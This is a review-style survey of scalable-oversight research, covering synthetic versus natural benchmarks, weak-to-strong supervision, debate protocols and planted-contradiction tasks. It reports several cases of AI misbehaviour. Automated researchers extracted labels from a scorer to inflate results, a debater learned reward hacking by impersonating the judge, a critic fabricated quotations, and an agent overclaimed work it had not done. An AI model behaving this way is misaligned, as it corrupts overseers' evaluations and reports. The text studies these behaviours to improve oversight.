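Zhao and colleagues traced these differences to retrieval heads, small components of a language model that find relevant text in the input and copy it. After training on real questions with three linked facts, Llama had 129 retrieval heads. It had 112 after training on the best synthetic data and only 74 after training on the symbols. The more closely a model's use of these heads resembled that of the model trained on real data, the better it generally did on the real task.

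The symbolic task engaged useful heads but did not teach the model to use them well. The researchers took the heads that both kinds of training had engaged and copied their activity from the model trained on real data into the one trained on symbols. This raised the second model's score on questions about one fact from 0.48 to 0.73.

These results do not transfer directly to oversight experiments, because data that is bad for training can still make a good test. But they do suggest that an experimenter with an open model can compare a synthetic task with a natural one by checking whether the model uses the same components for both, rather than by how similar the tasks look.

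### Oolong: counting in generated collections and in real transcripts

The studies of long documents mostly compare synthetic searches with a mixture of natural tasks, so the tasks differ in much more than the source of the text. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison. Its synthetic and natural halves both require a model to examine many items in a long text and combine the results, and a program can score the answers in both.

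The synthetic half recombines real sentences. The researchers took ten labeled datasets, such as text messages marked as spam or not and news headlines sorted by topic. They removed the labels, gave each item an invented date and user number, and combined the items into collections of between 1,000 and 4 million tokens. A question might ask which topic is most common, how many items from certain users are spam, or whether one label became more frequent after a certain date. The program that assembles each collection computes the correct answer from the removed labels. Numerical answers earn partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count that is off by three earns 0.42.

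The natural half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, an unscripted show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Episodes last four or five hours, and their transcripts average 55,000 tokens. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand and checked the records over several rounds. Bertsch and colleagues used these records as the answer key for questions such as how many rolls an episode contains. Few natural texts come with such a record, which is one reason other researchers plant contradictions in stories instead.

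Because the show is popular, models may have memorised the statistics. To check, the researchers asked three models 100 of the questions without the transcripts, naming only the episodes. In the best single run, a model answered six correctly, apparently by guessing.

The shortest natural texts are close in length to the 64K collections, so scores at those lengths give the fairest comparison.

| Model | Synthetic half, 64K tokens | Natural half, 55K tokens |
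|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.2 | 47.9 |

Across all 20 models in the benchmark's results, ρ at these lengths works out at 0.75. Much of the agreement comes from including very weak models. For the nine closed-weight models, which are from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ρ is only 0.50.

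DeepSeek-R1 is the most striking exception. Averaged over inputs from 8K to 128K tokens, it scored 13.1 on the synthetic half, which is worse than random guessing. On the natural half, it averaged 32.0 and beat both o4-mini and GPT-5 nano. Of 2,400 of its synthetic attempts that were checked, 56% gave no answer and 76% broke off mid-sentence. R1 apparently tried to label every item before deciding which ones mattered, and ran out of room. That strategy works badly on the synthetic half, where nearly every line matters. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, ran out of room in the same way and scored zero on the synthetic half. Without these two models, ρ rises from 0.75 to 0.87.

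An experimenter shouldn't drop the two models just because they weaken the correlation, but should record unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. At 256K tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the synthetic questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of them right. Over all questions, that is about 17% for GPT-5.2 and 37% for GPT-5, so the older model scores much higher even though it was wrong more often when it answered. GPT-5.2 may have been more accurate on the questions it answered because it skipped harder ones. Even so, an overseer might well prefer an assistant that declines a job to one that returns a wrong count, and the overall score treats both as failures.

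### What makes Oolong difficult

A model can fail on the synthetic half by mislabelling items, or by losing track of which ones matter and how many there are. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels back into the text. Four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. The bottleneck was therefore identifying and aggregating the relevant items, not labelling them.

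This finding partly reflects how the researchers chose the items. They picked classification tasks they found easy and removed any item that two modest models both mislabelled. The result shows that a model can fail when it has to combine trivial judgments, but it is not evidence that judgment would be the easy part if experts disagreed about the labels. In a similar test on the natural half, adding background on spells and dice rolls improved GPT-5's score by only 3.5 points, although counting dice rolls also takes little judgment.

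The synthetic half is also much easier to divide among workers than the transcripts are. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could solve it by having a model label each item separately and a program count the labels, which is factored cognition with one item per worker. In the transcripts, players may discuss one spell over many turns, return to it much later, or go back and change what happened, so two workers with different pages could easily count the same spell twice. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when a simple agent let it search the transcripts and run code than when it read them in full. A protocol that splits up the text may therefore perform better on the synthetic half than it would on the transcripts.

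Later work has greatly improved scores on the synthetic half. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares four ways of using GPT-5 on 199 of its questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens.

| How GPT-5 worked | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading the whole text | 59.2 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4 |
| Coding agent | 71.8 |
| Agent that can call further agents with their own tools | 81.4 |

The 22-point gain came entirely from how GPT-5 did the task, since the model stayed the same. These results cover only the half that is easy to split, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain on the transcripts.

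Scores from different experiments cannot be combined into one ranking. *TrajLong* (2026) reports 78.2 on the synthetic half for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Bertsch reports an average of 55.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash. The most likely explanation for Pro's lower score is a difference in set-up, such as input length or the amount of reasoning allowed. Anyone testing transfer should run every system under the same conditions.

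Frontier models have largely saturated RULER but not yet the synthetic half of Oolong, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026). Its comparison used GPT-5.4, which is no longer a leading model, so the best models may now be closer to the maximum score than the paper suggests. Once they saturate the synthetic half too, their scores on it will stop predicting anything about them, and someone will have to make it harder.

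### Tuning a method to a crisp score

All these comparisons rank systems that nobody had tuned to the particular synthetic task. But in practice, a designer will try many versions of a protocol and keep the one that scores best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) shows how this selection can affect transfer.

The project concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for an AI that they cannot fully check. The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

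PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's own score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 65%, the strong model has recovered a quarter of the gap between *W* and *C*, so PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a task that involves judging which of two chatbot replies is better. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

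Anthropic next tried the two best methods on mathematics and code. The best had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second had 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. The technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) explains that the second method relies heavily on what the strong model can do without training, which was much less on code than on mathematics.

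In a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to compare replies. One trial of one method is not enough to show that the ideas cannot work at that scale.

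This is evidence about optimising for a crisp measure, since the automated researchers had a single number that they could try to raise as often as they liked. It is not evidence about synthetic structure as such, because none of the three datasets has program-generated dependencies like those in the loan records, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies takes some judgment.

They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one of them noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the weak teacher. On code, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and found that limiting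 submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

The usual safeguard is to test a method on held-out questions of a different kind or difficulty. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data passed that test too, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. A synthetic task is likely to have this weakness, since one rule generates both the tuning problems and the held-out problems. A protocol tuned on loan records could exploit where the generator tends to put duplicates and keep that advantage on every new batch. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and testing the results on new ones. A protocol designer would therefore keep at least one natural task out of the tuning and measure the rank correlation again among the tuned protocols, because a correlation found among untuned ones may no longer hold.

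## Comparing protocols when the judge lacks facts and when the judge lacks skill

Experiments on debate are the closest thing to a transfer test for oversight protocols. Researchers have tried debate on stories, exam questions, code, puzzles and mathematics. In the best-known experiments, the experimenters deliberately hide the text that the question is about from the judge. In most of the later ones, the judge sees everything but is less able than the debaters.

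In an information asymmetry, the AI has facts that the judge cannot look up, as when an official must approve the bridge report without opening it. In a capability asymmetry, the judge has the same material as the AI but is worse at reasoning about it, as when the official has the whole report but can't follow the stress calculations. Overseers of advanced AI will probably face both.

### Hiding the story from the judge

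Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard questions about science-fiction stories of around 6,000 tokens. Each debate went as follows:

1. The judge, who never sees the full story, reads a question and two answers, one of them correct, and gives a probability for each.
2. Two debaters who have read the story each defend one answer. An opening statement can have 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can trust them.
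3. The judge comments and updates the probabilities, then either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.
4. The experimenters compare the judge's final probabilities with the answer key.

Because the stories are fiction, prior knowledge hardly helps. In 91% of the debates, the judge started between 45% and 55%.

The experimenters compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. When people played the experts, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

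In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear result with AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Judge's accuracy (%) | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
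| People judging people (Michael) | – | 74 | 84 |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael) | – | 80 | 78 |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| AI judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since future models will presumably be more persuasive.

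Besides accuracy, Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people but −1.24 for consultancies with people, and both AI conditions also fell below −1. Judges in those three conditions were right far more often than chance, but they were so overconfident when wrong, and took so many rounds, that they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start.

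Most of the mistakes resemble the failures in the loan-record tasks, where no single worker sees all the decisive records. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates between human debaters, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence in the story. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of error in debates was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because that debater chose poor quotations.

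### Letting the judge see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the advantage remains when nothing is hidden from the judge. Three of their nine tasks hid an article from the judge. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength acted as judges.

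When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat answering without help for every judge except the weakest. But giving the judge the article worked better than any protocol, even for weak judges. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate's advantage mostly disappeared.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better |
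| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | worse |

The one favourable result had a p-value of 0.037. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one would still show a gain this significant by chance up to about one time in seven. The difference on the image questions was not significant.

Whether debate's advantage transferred therefore depends on the baseline. Debate beat consultancy whether or not the judge could see the material, but consultancy is a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Debate was clearly better than a judge working alone only when it gave the judge access to something new.

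The hidden and visible tasks also differ in subject, so the hiding may not explain the whole change. However, the study does test one set of science questions, GPQA, both with a hidden article that explains the answer and with no article. This design is worth copying because it keeps the questions the same.

Kenton and colleagues describe the judge in hidden-passage experiments as artificially limited. Hiding a passage simulates an AI that knows things its overseer doesn't, but not one that is better at mathematics, logic or creative work. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and AI to include all of these. Khan and colleagues say their results depend on the quotation tool. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

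The weak results on material the judges can see may also be partly due to how the judges were trained. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are trained far more on answering questions than on judging debates. If so, training the judges on debates might restore the advantage.

### What judge accuracy leaves out

In another part of the 2024 study, a single adviser chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Such judges can be quite accurate if the adviser is usually right, but they offer little protection when the adviser is wrong.

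Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this to the extreme with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With a truthful AI, the judge's accuracy would be excellent even though there is no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, telling the AI to defend the correct answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. Let *T* be the probability that the judge gives the correct answer when the AI defends it, and *F* the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the AI defends that. The agent score difference is

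ASD = log *T* − log *F*

Suppose an AI adviser tells officials the truth about bridges 90% of the time. One official always believes it. Another questions it, then assigns its claims an 80% probability when they are true and a 30% probability when they are false.

| | Average probability given to the truth | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Official who always believes | 90% | log 1 − log 1 = 0 |
| Official who asks questions | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% | log 0.8 − log 0.3 ≈ 0.98 |

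The trusting official is more accurate, but an AI trained to convince that official gets no extra reward for honesty. If the adviser started lying half the time, the trusting official's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the other official's would fall only to 75%.

When identical debaters make their arguments simultaneously, the two runs produce the same debate, so *F* is 1 − *T* and ASD gives no information beyond the judge's own score. ASD is useful for comparing debate with protocols in which the AI has no opponent. It also makes the unaided judge a fair baseline when a text is hidden from the judge, because ASD measures what the AI gains by telling the truth rather than how much the judge knows. Rewarding an AI for agreeing with an unaided judge means rewarding it for repeating what the judge already believes.

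The trial of the measure was small, with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. No information was hidden from the judge, but some debaters and advisers had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The published scores use squared errors instead of logarithms, and that formula simplifies to 2 × (*T* − *F*).

| Protocol | ASD, squared-error version |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
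| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The unaided judge gave the true answer an average probability of 81%, and simultaneous debate raised this to about 85%. In consultancy, the judge rated a claim only 14 to 18 percentage points more probable when it was true than when it was false, so this judge did much worse questioning an adviser than working alone.

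The squared-error version of ASD adds less than its motivation suggests, because it only rescales the average probability that the judge assigns to the true answer when a consultant defends each answer half the time, as in the hidden-passage experiments. It therefore adds most when the AI chooses its own side. It also relies on models being able to play both an honest and a dishonest adviser convincingly when told to.

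### A critic for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported clearer gains with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids.

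The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The experimenters also recorded how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
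| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three pairs that gained, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

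Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check. For example, if a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can trace that input through the code. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. Five pairs is also a small sample.

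The overall difference in skill between debater and judge poorly predicted whether debate would help. Working alone, the larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge, and this pair gained from debate. The smaller Qwen pair had a larger difference, 13.2 points, but did not gain. An experimenter who wants to create a capability asymmetry should therefore measure how well each model judges solutions as well as how well it solves problems.

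Rebuttals after the critic's first statement changed almost nothing. In the pairs that gained, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The critics had no incentive to mislead, so this experiment mostly shows that a judge can use an honest, better-informed opinion, which is easier than resisting a dishonest one.

### Training models to win

Critics have an incentive to mislead when training rewards them for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. As "Alice" it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it argues that Alice's solution is wrong. A weaker judge, which does not learn, votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. In the comparison condition, the judge sees only Alice's solution.

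When Alice's reward came from the judge's verdicts, her best accuracy was 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with him. It was 77.3% when the experimenters instead rewarded her for matching the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of reward.

The results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge (reward hacking). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy high through further training is much safer to use.

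This success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave Bob little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge by default unless they are restricted in some way.

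They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob improved results with this judge, but not with the normal one. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals didn't help, but they did not train their debaters, so their result may not hold when debaters are trained. Against the weakened judge, Bob often relied on bluffs, including made-up quotations from Alice. The software in the hidden-passage experiments would have exposed these quotations immediately.

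### When the advisers settle it themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (July 2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose replacing debate with cooperation. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, and each may switch to the other's answer. They continue until they agree or have had five turns, and then a weak judge reads the exchange and decides. The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where exactly one of the two models had started out right. The results are averages over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two judges.

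| Who decided, and how | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge, after separate advice from each model | 57.0% |
| Judge, after the models tried to agree | 62.1% |
| The better model alone, by its first answer | 64.6% |

Working alone, the judge had to choose among all the options. A debate narrows the choice to two answers, one of which is right, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rise in accuracy from 19.6% to 49.2% is therefore not evidence that the judge learned anything from the arguments.

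Cooperation did better than debate, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, which makes the protocol very close to OpenTrust. Cooperation's score of 62.1% mostly measures which model defers to the other, and it is slightly below what the better model scored alone. With stronger judges, cooperation lost its advantage over debate.

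Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions honestly, and argue that dishonest models would undermine both protocols to a similar degree. They did not test this claim, and it seems doubtful. When cooperating, two models with the same dishonest aim could agree on a wrong answer, whereas a debate at least rewards each for exposing the other. Cooperation may be a good way to get answers from models that people already trust, but a high score for it is weak evidence that it would help people oversee models they don't trust.

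### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, creates the gap differently. The debates concern little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argues for a true statement and for a false one. The judges see no source text. The facts were probably in the models' training data, but most people have not come across them. About half the human judges in each condition began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

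| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The change for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. A single adviser did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of 92 people, 38 were right before the debates and 53 were right afterward. Since they started below 50%, their accuracy would have risen even if the debates had only confused them into guessing. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about one time in 11. The models that failed to improve had also started with far higher accuracy than people reached after the debates.

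According to the paper, debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This explanation fits the results for the models that already knew the facts, but it doesn't explain why Gemma got so much worse. It seems more likely that Gemma was too weak a judge to follow the arguments.

### Two readings of the hidden-passage results

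On one reading of these experiments, hiding passages tests the judge's access to facts but barely tests its judgment. The judge in the story experiments errs mainly because a decisive claim never came up, as does the judge in a simulated debate. This reading explains why giving judges the article beat every protocol, and why debate lost most of its advantage in 2024 when nothing was hidden. It does not explain the later gains on code, puzzles and mathematics, where the judge could see the whole problem.

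On the other reading, hiding passages correctly isolates the one thing that debate supplies, a decisive point that a one-sided adviser would leave out. The story experiments are good evidence for this. Judges did better after debates than after hearing from consultants, even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%. Having someone with a motive to find the right text helped more than having more text. Critics helped with code and puzzles in a similar way, by pointing to a failing input or an inconsistent grid that the judge could have found alone but hadn't.

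Neither reading explains why debate did no better than chance on the expert-level questions, where the debaters knew a great deal that the judges didn't. A likely explanation is that the judge must also be able to check the decisive point once someone raises it. Software did the checking in the story experiments, and a moderately capable model can trace an input through a program. But a judge who knows little chemistry can't tell which of two confident chemists has made the mistake. With that condition added, the second reading fits most of the results, but it is still a hypothesis fitted to known results, from studies that used different models, prompts and baselines.

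An experimenter could test how much checking matters by running the same debates about hidden stories with and without certified quotations. If it matters as much as this suggests, most of debate's advantage should disappear without certification. Another group of judges could receive the quotations without the arguments. If they did just as well, debate would be helping by finding the text, and a good search tool might replace it.

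None of these experiments tests judgment on a question with no agreed answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closest in subject, since its judges assess strongly disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. With AI judges, a confident but wrong adviser sharply reduced accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. But accuracy in that study still means agreement with the facts. When the question is whether the bridge report gives too little weight to people who would lose their homes, a debater can quote their letters and software can verify the quotations, but the judge still has to decide how much the letters should count. The same difficulty remains in the fuzzy subtasks left over after someone splits up a research question.

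In the story experiments, debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable in about 10% of cases. Michael and colleagues note that such a debate turns into an argument about what the question's author had in mind, because that is what the answer key rewards. In real use there is no such author, and the right answer depends on the judge's own situation, purposes and values, which the debaters would have to ask about or infer. They could also persuade the judge to see the question in a way that leads to an answer against the judge's interests, and an answer key written in advance would not reveal this.

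## Planting dependencies in natural text

When a natural text has no answer key like Oolong's dice records, an experimenter can plant a known flaw in it. Take a 270-page report on whether moving tenants out of damp flats made them less lonely. In chapter 2, the researchers write that 1,200 tenants took part. In chapter 5, they write that each tenant spent two hours alone with an interviewer. A staffing note in chapter 8 adds that the study had a single interviewer, with 1,600 hours for interviews. But the interviews would have taken

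1,200 × 2 = 2,400 hours

so at least one of the three statements must be false.

Any two of the three passages are compatible. Two interviewers could conduct 1,200 two-hour interviews. One interviewer with 1,600 hours could see all 1,200 tenants for 80 minutes each, or 800 of them for two hours. A reader needs all three passages to find the conflict, whereas two were enough in the example of the bridge's weight limit and the lorries.

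### Building the task

Suppose the real study had two interviewers with 1,600 hours each, so nothing was wrong with it. An experimenter can turn the report into a hybrid task in seven steps.

The first step is to choose a judgment to test and a text that requires it. Here the judgment is noticing that separate accounts of the same work are inconsistent. The text should be too recent for models to have memorised it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors only in papers that appeared after the training cutoffs of all the models they used. The text should also be sound. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, chose papers that had passed peer review, because a model that found a genuine mistake instead of the planted one would lose points.

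Next, the experimenter lists the report's claims with their page numbers and looks for groups of claims that limit one another. Staff numbers, working hours, dates and budgets are good places to look. The list has to include every repetition of a claim, since a summary on page 3 that still mentioned two interviewers would reveal the change.

The distance between the passages should suit how the protocol will divide the text. In an example from *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), one sentence warns that higher freight costs would squeeze profit margins, and the next claims that margins are insulated from freight costs. Any worker who receives that paragraph has both contradictory sentences. In the tenant study, the passages are on pages 40, 135 and 230, for a dispersion of 188/267, or 0.70. The dispersion would be the same if the middle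 passage were on page 41, but one worker could then easily receive two of the three passages, so the experimenter should record every position. If the passages are too close together, the experimenter can pick a different group of claims or move one, for example by shifting the staffing note to an appendix.

Then the experimenter alters one claim. The staffing note is the best candidate because few other pages depend on it. Changing the number of participants would mean recalculating every table in the report.

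The experimenter now has to repair the surrounding text. Chapter 5 may describe how closely the two interviewers' ratings agreed, the budget may list two salaries, and the acknowledgements may thank both by name. If any of this remains, a worker can spot the change without multiplying anything. The experimenter also has to rule out innocent explanations. The word "alone" excludes group interviews, and the staffing note should exclude volunteers. But the repairs mustn't resolve the conflict, as shortening the interviews to 80 minutes would.

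The next step is verification. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, accepted the answer key for 300 program-written credit memos only after three sources agreed on every label. These were the program that wrote the memo, a second program that recalculated the label from the finished text, and a language model that read the memo without seeing either result. No program generated the tenant study, so people have to do more of the checking. They should confirm that the three statements can't all be true together, but that any two of them can. If checkers find a conflict between just two, the task is easier than the experimenter intended.

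Finally, the experimenter adds matched unaltered texts, such as the original report with two interviewers. Without them, a system that always reported a conflict would get a perfect score. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) planted 16 contradictions in four long documents and also prepared clean versions without them. When five workers divided each document, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning found 26% of the contradictions, the most of any model tested, but it also reported a contradiction in 9 of 96 checks on the clean versions. Grok-4 found none of the contradictions and raised no false alarms.

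### When no worker receives all three passages

Suppose the report has nine chapters, and nine workers read one each. They tell a manager that the sample is large, the interviews are thorough and the staff costs are low. Each summary is accurate, and together they seem to describe an efficient study. The manager can find the problem only if the summaries include the 1,200 participants, the two-hour interviews and the 1,600 staff hours. The staff hours are the most likely to be left out, because nothing in chapter 8 suggests that they matter.

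Comparing the chapters in pairs doesn't help, because a worker who reads any of the 36 pairs will correctly find no contradiction. Workers who can read three chapters at once could use the three-by-three grid that covers every pair of nine records in 12 calls. But those calls cover only 12 of the 84 possible groups of three, so the chance that one of them includes the right three chapters is one in seven. Covering every group would take 84 calls.

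A manager who thought to ask how many hours the interviews needed, and how many were available, could find the answer with three lookups. A group can therefore fail because no single worker received all the figures or because nobody thought of the question. If the group succeeds only when the experimenter supplies the question, it lacks the judgment that the task was meant to test.

Fukui measured how dividing a document affects a model's ability to find contradictions between two sections. In one contract, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration, while another sends disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. A model either read the whole document or acted as five workers, who each reviewed a fixed part before a final step merged their reviews. In the main experiment, the section labels given to the workers didn't match the documents, so Fukui repeated the test on two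 of the documents with corrected labels, using Claude Opus 4.7. The model found 70 of 80 contradictions when it read everything and 12 of 80 when five workers divided the text. With the divided text, it found 25% of the contradictions in one document and 5% in the other. Fukui attributes the difference between the documents to the split, which could leave both sides of some conflicts with the same worker. This is a good reason to check where the conflicting sections fall in the actual split.

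The fall from 70 to 12 is large, but it mostly follows from having the workers review their parts independently. A protocol that lets workers question one another might do much better. The 70 is the more useful figure because it shows that the model could recognise the contradictions when it had both sections.

Some misses may have a different cause. In one run, two workers wrote in their private notes that the contract favoured one party throughout, but the final report flagged none of the four contradictions. Fukui concludes that the model perceived the defects and did not treat them as worth reporting. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a contract can favour one party in every clause without contradicting itself. Still, comparing private notes with the final report is an easy way to find where a fact was lost.

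The experimenter should also log what each worker opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported having "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a codebase. The claim was true, but the agent had not opened 85 of the modules and missed two of the four planted defects.

Dividing the questions has a different effect from dividing the text. Liu had three agents each check the same memo against two of six requirements. Every agent read the whole memo, so there was no information bottleneck. Some of the defects came with a plausible explanation, such as a lower income figure that supposedly left out overtime. On three of the four models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of these defects than a single agent that checked all six requirements. On the fourth, the single agent caught them all. The teams also raised more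 false alarms on every model, so accuracy hardly changed when Liu weighted missed defects and false alarms equally.

### How closely the planted facts fit the text

The loosest way to build a hybrid task is to drop unrelated facts into a book. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters sentences from bAbI's toy stories through old novels. In one planted sentence Mary picks up the milk, in another she walks to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. Because the novel text can be any length, the tests went up to 50 million tokens.

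Kuratov and colleagues planted two sentences in a novel, one about milk and one about a hallway, and asked a question that depends on both. A search tool often found the sentence about milk but missed the one about the hallway, which doesn't resemble the question. Popular models in 2024 made effective use of only 10–20% of the text they could take in. Yet a model with 137 million parameters, tiny even for 2024, stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens after being trained on the task. This kind of planting suits a test of how much workers can read. But the novel has no bearing on the answer, and its style makes the planted sentences easy to pick out, so a worker can pass without understanding anything about the book.

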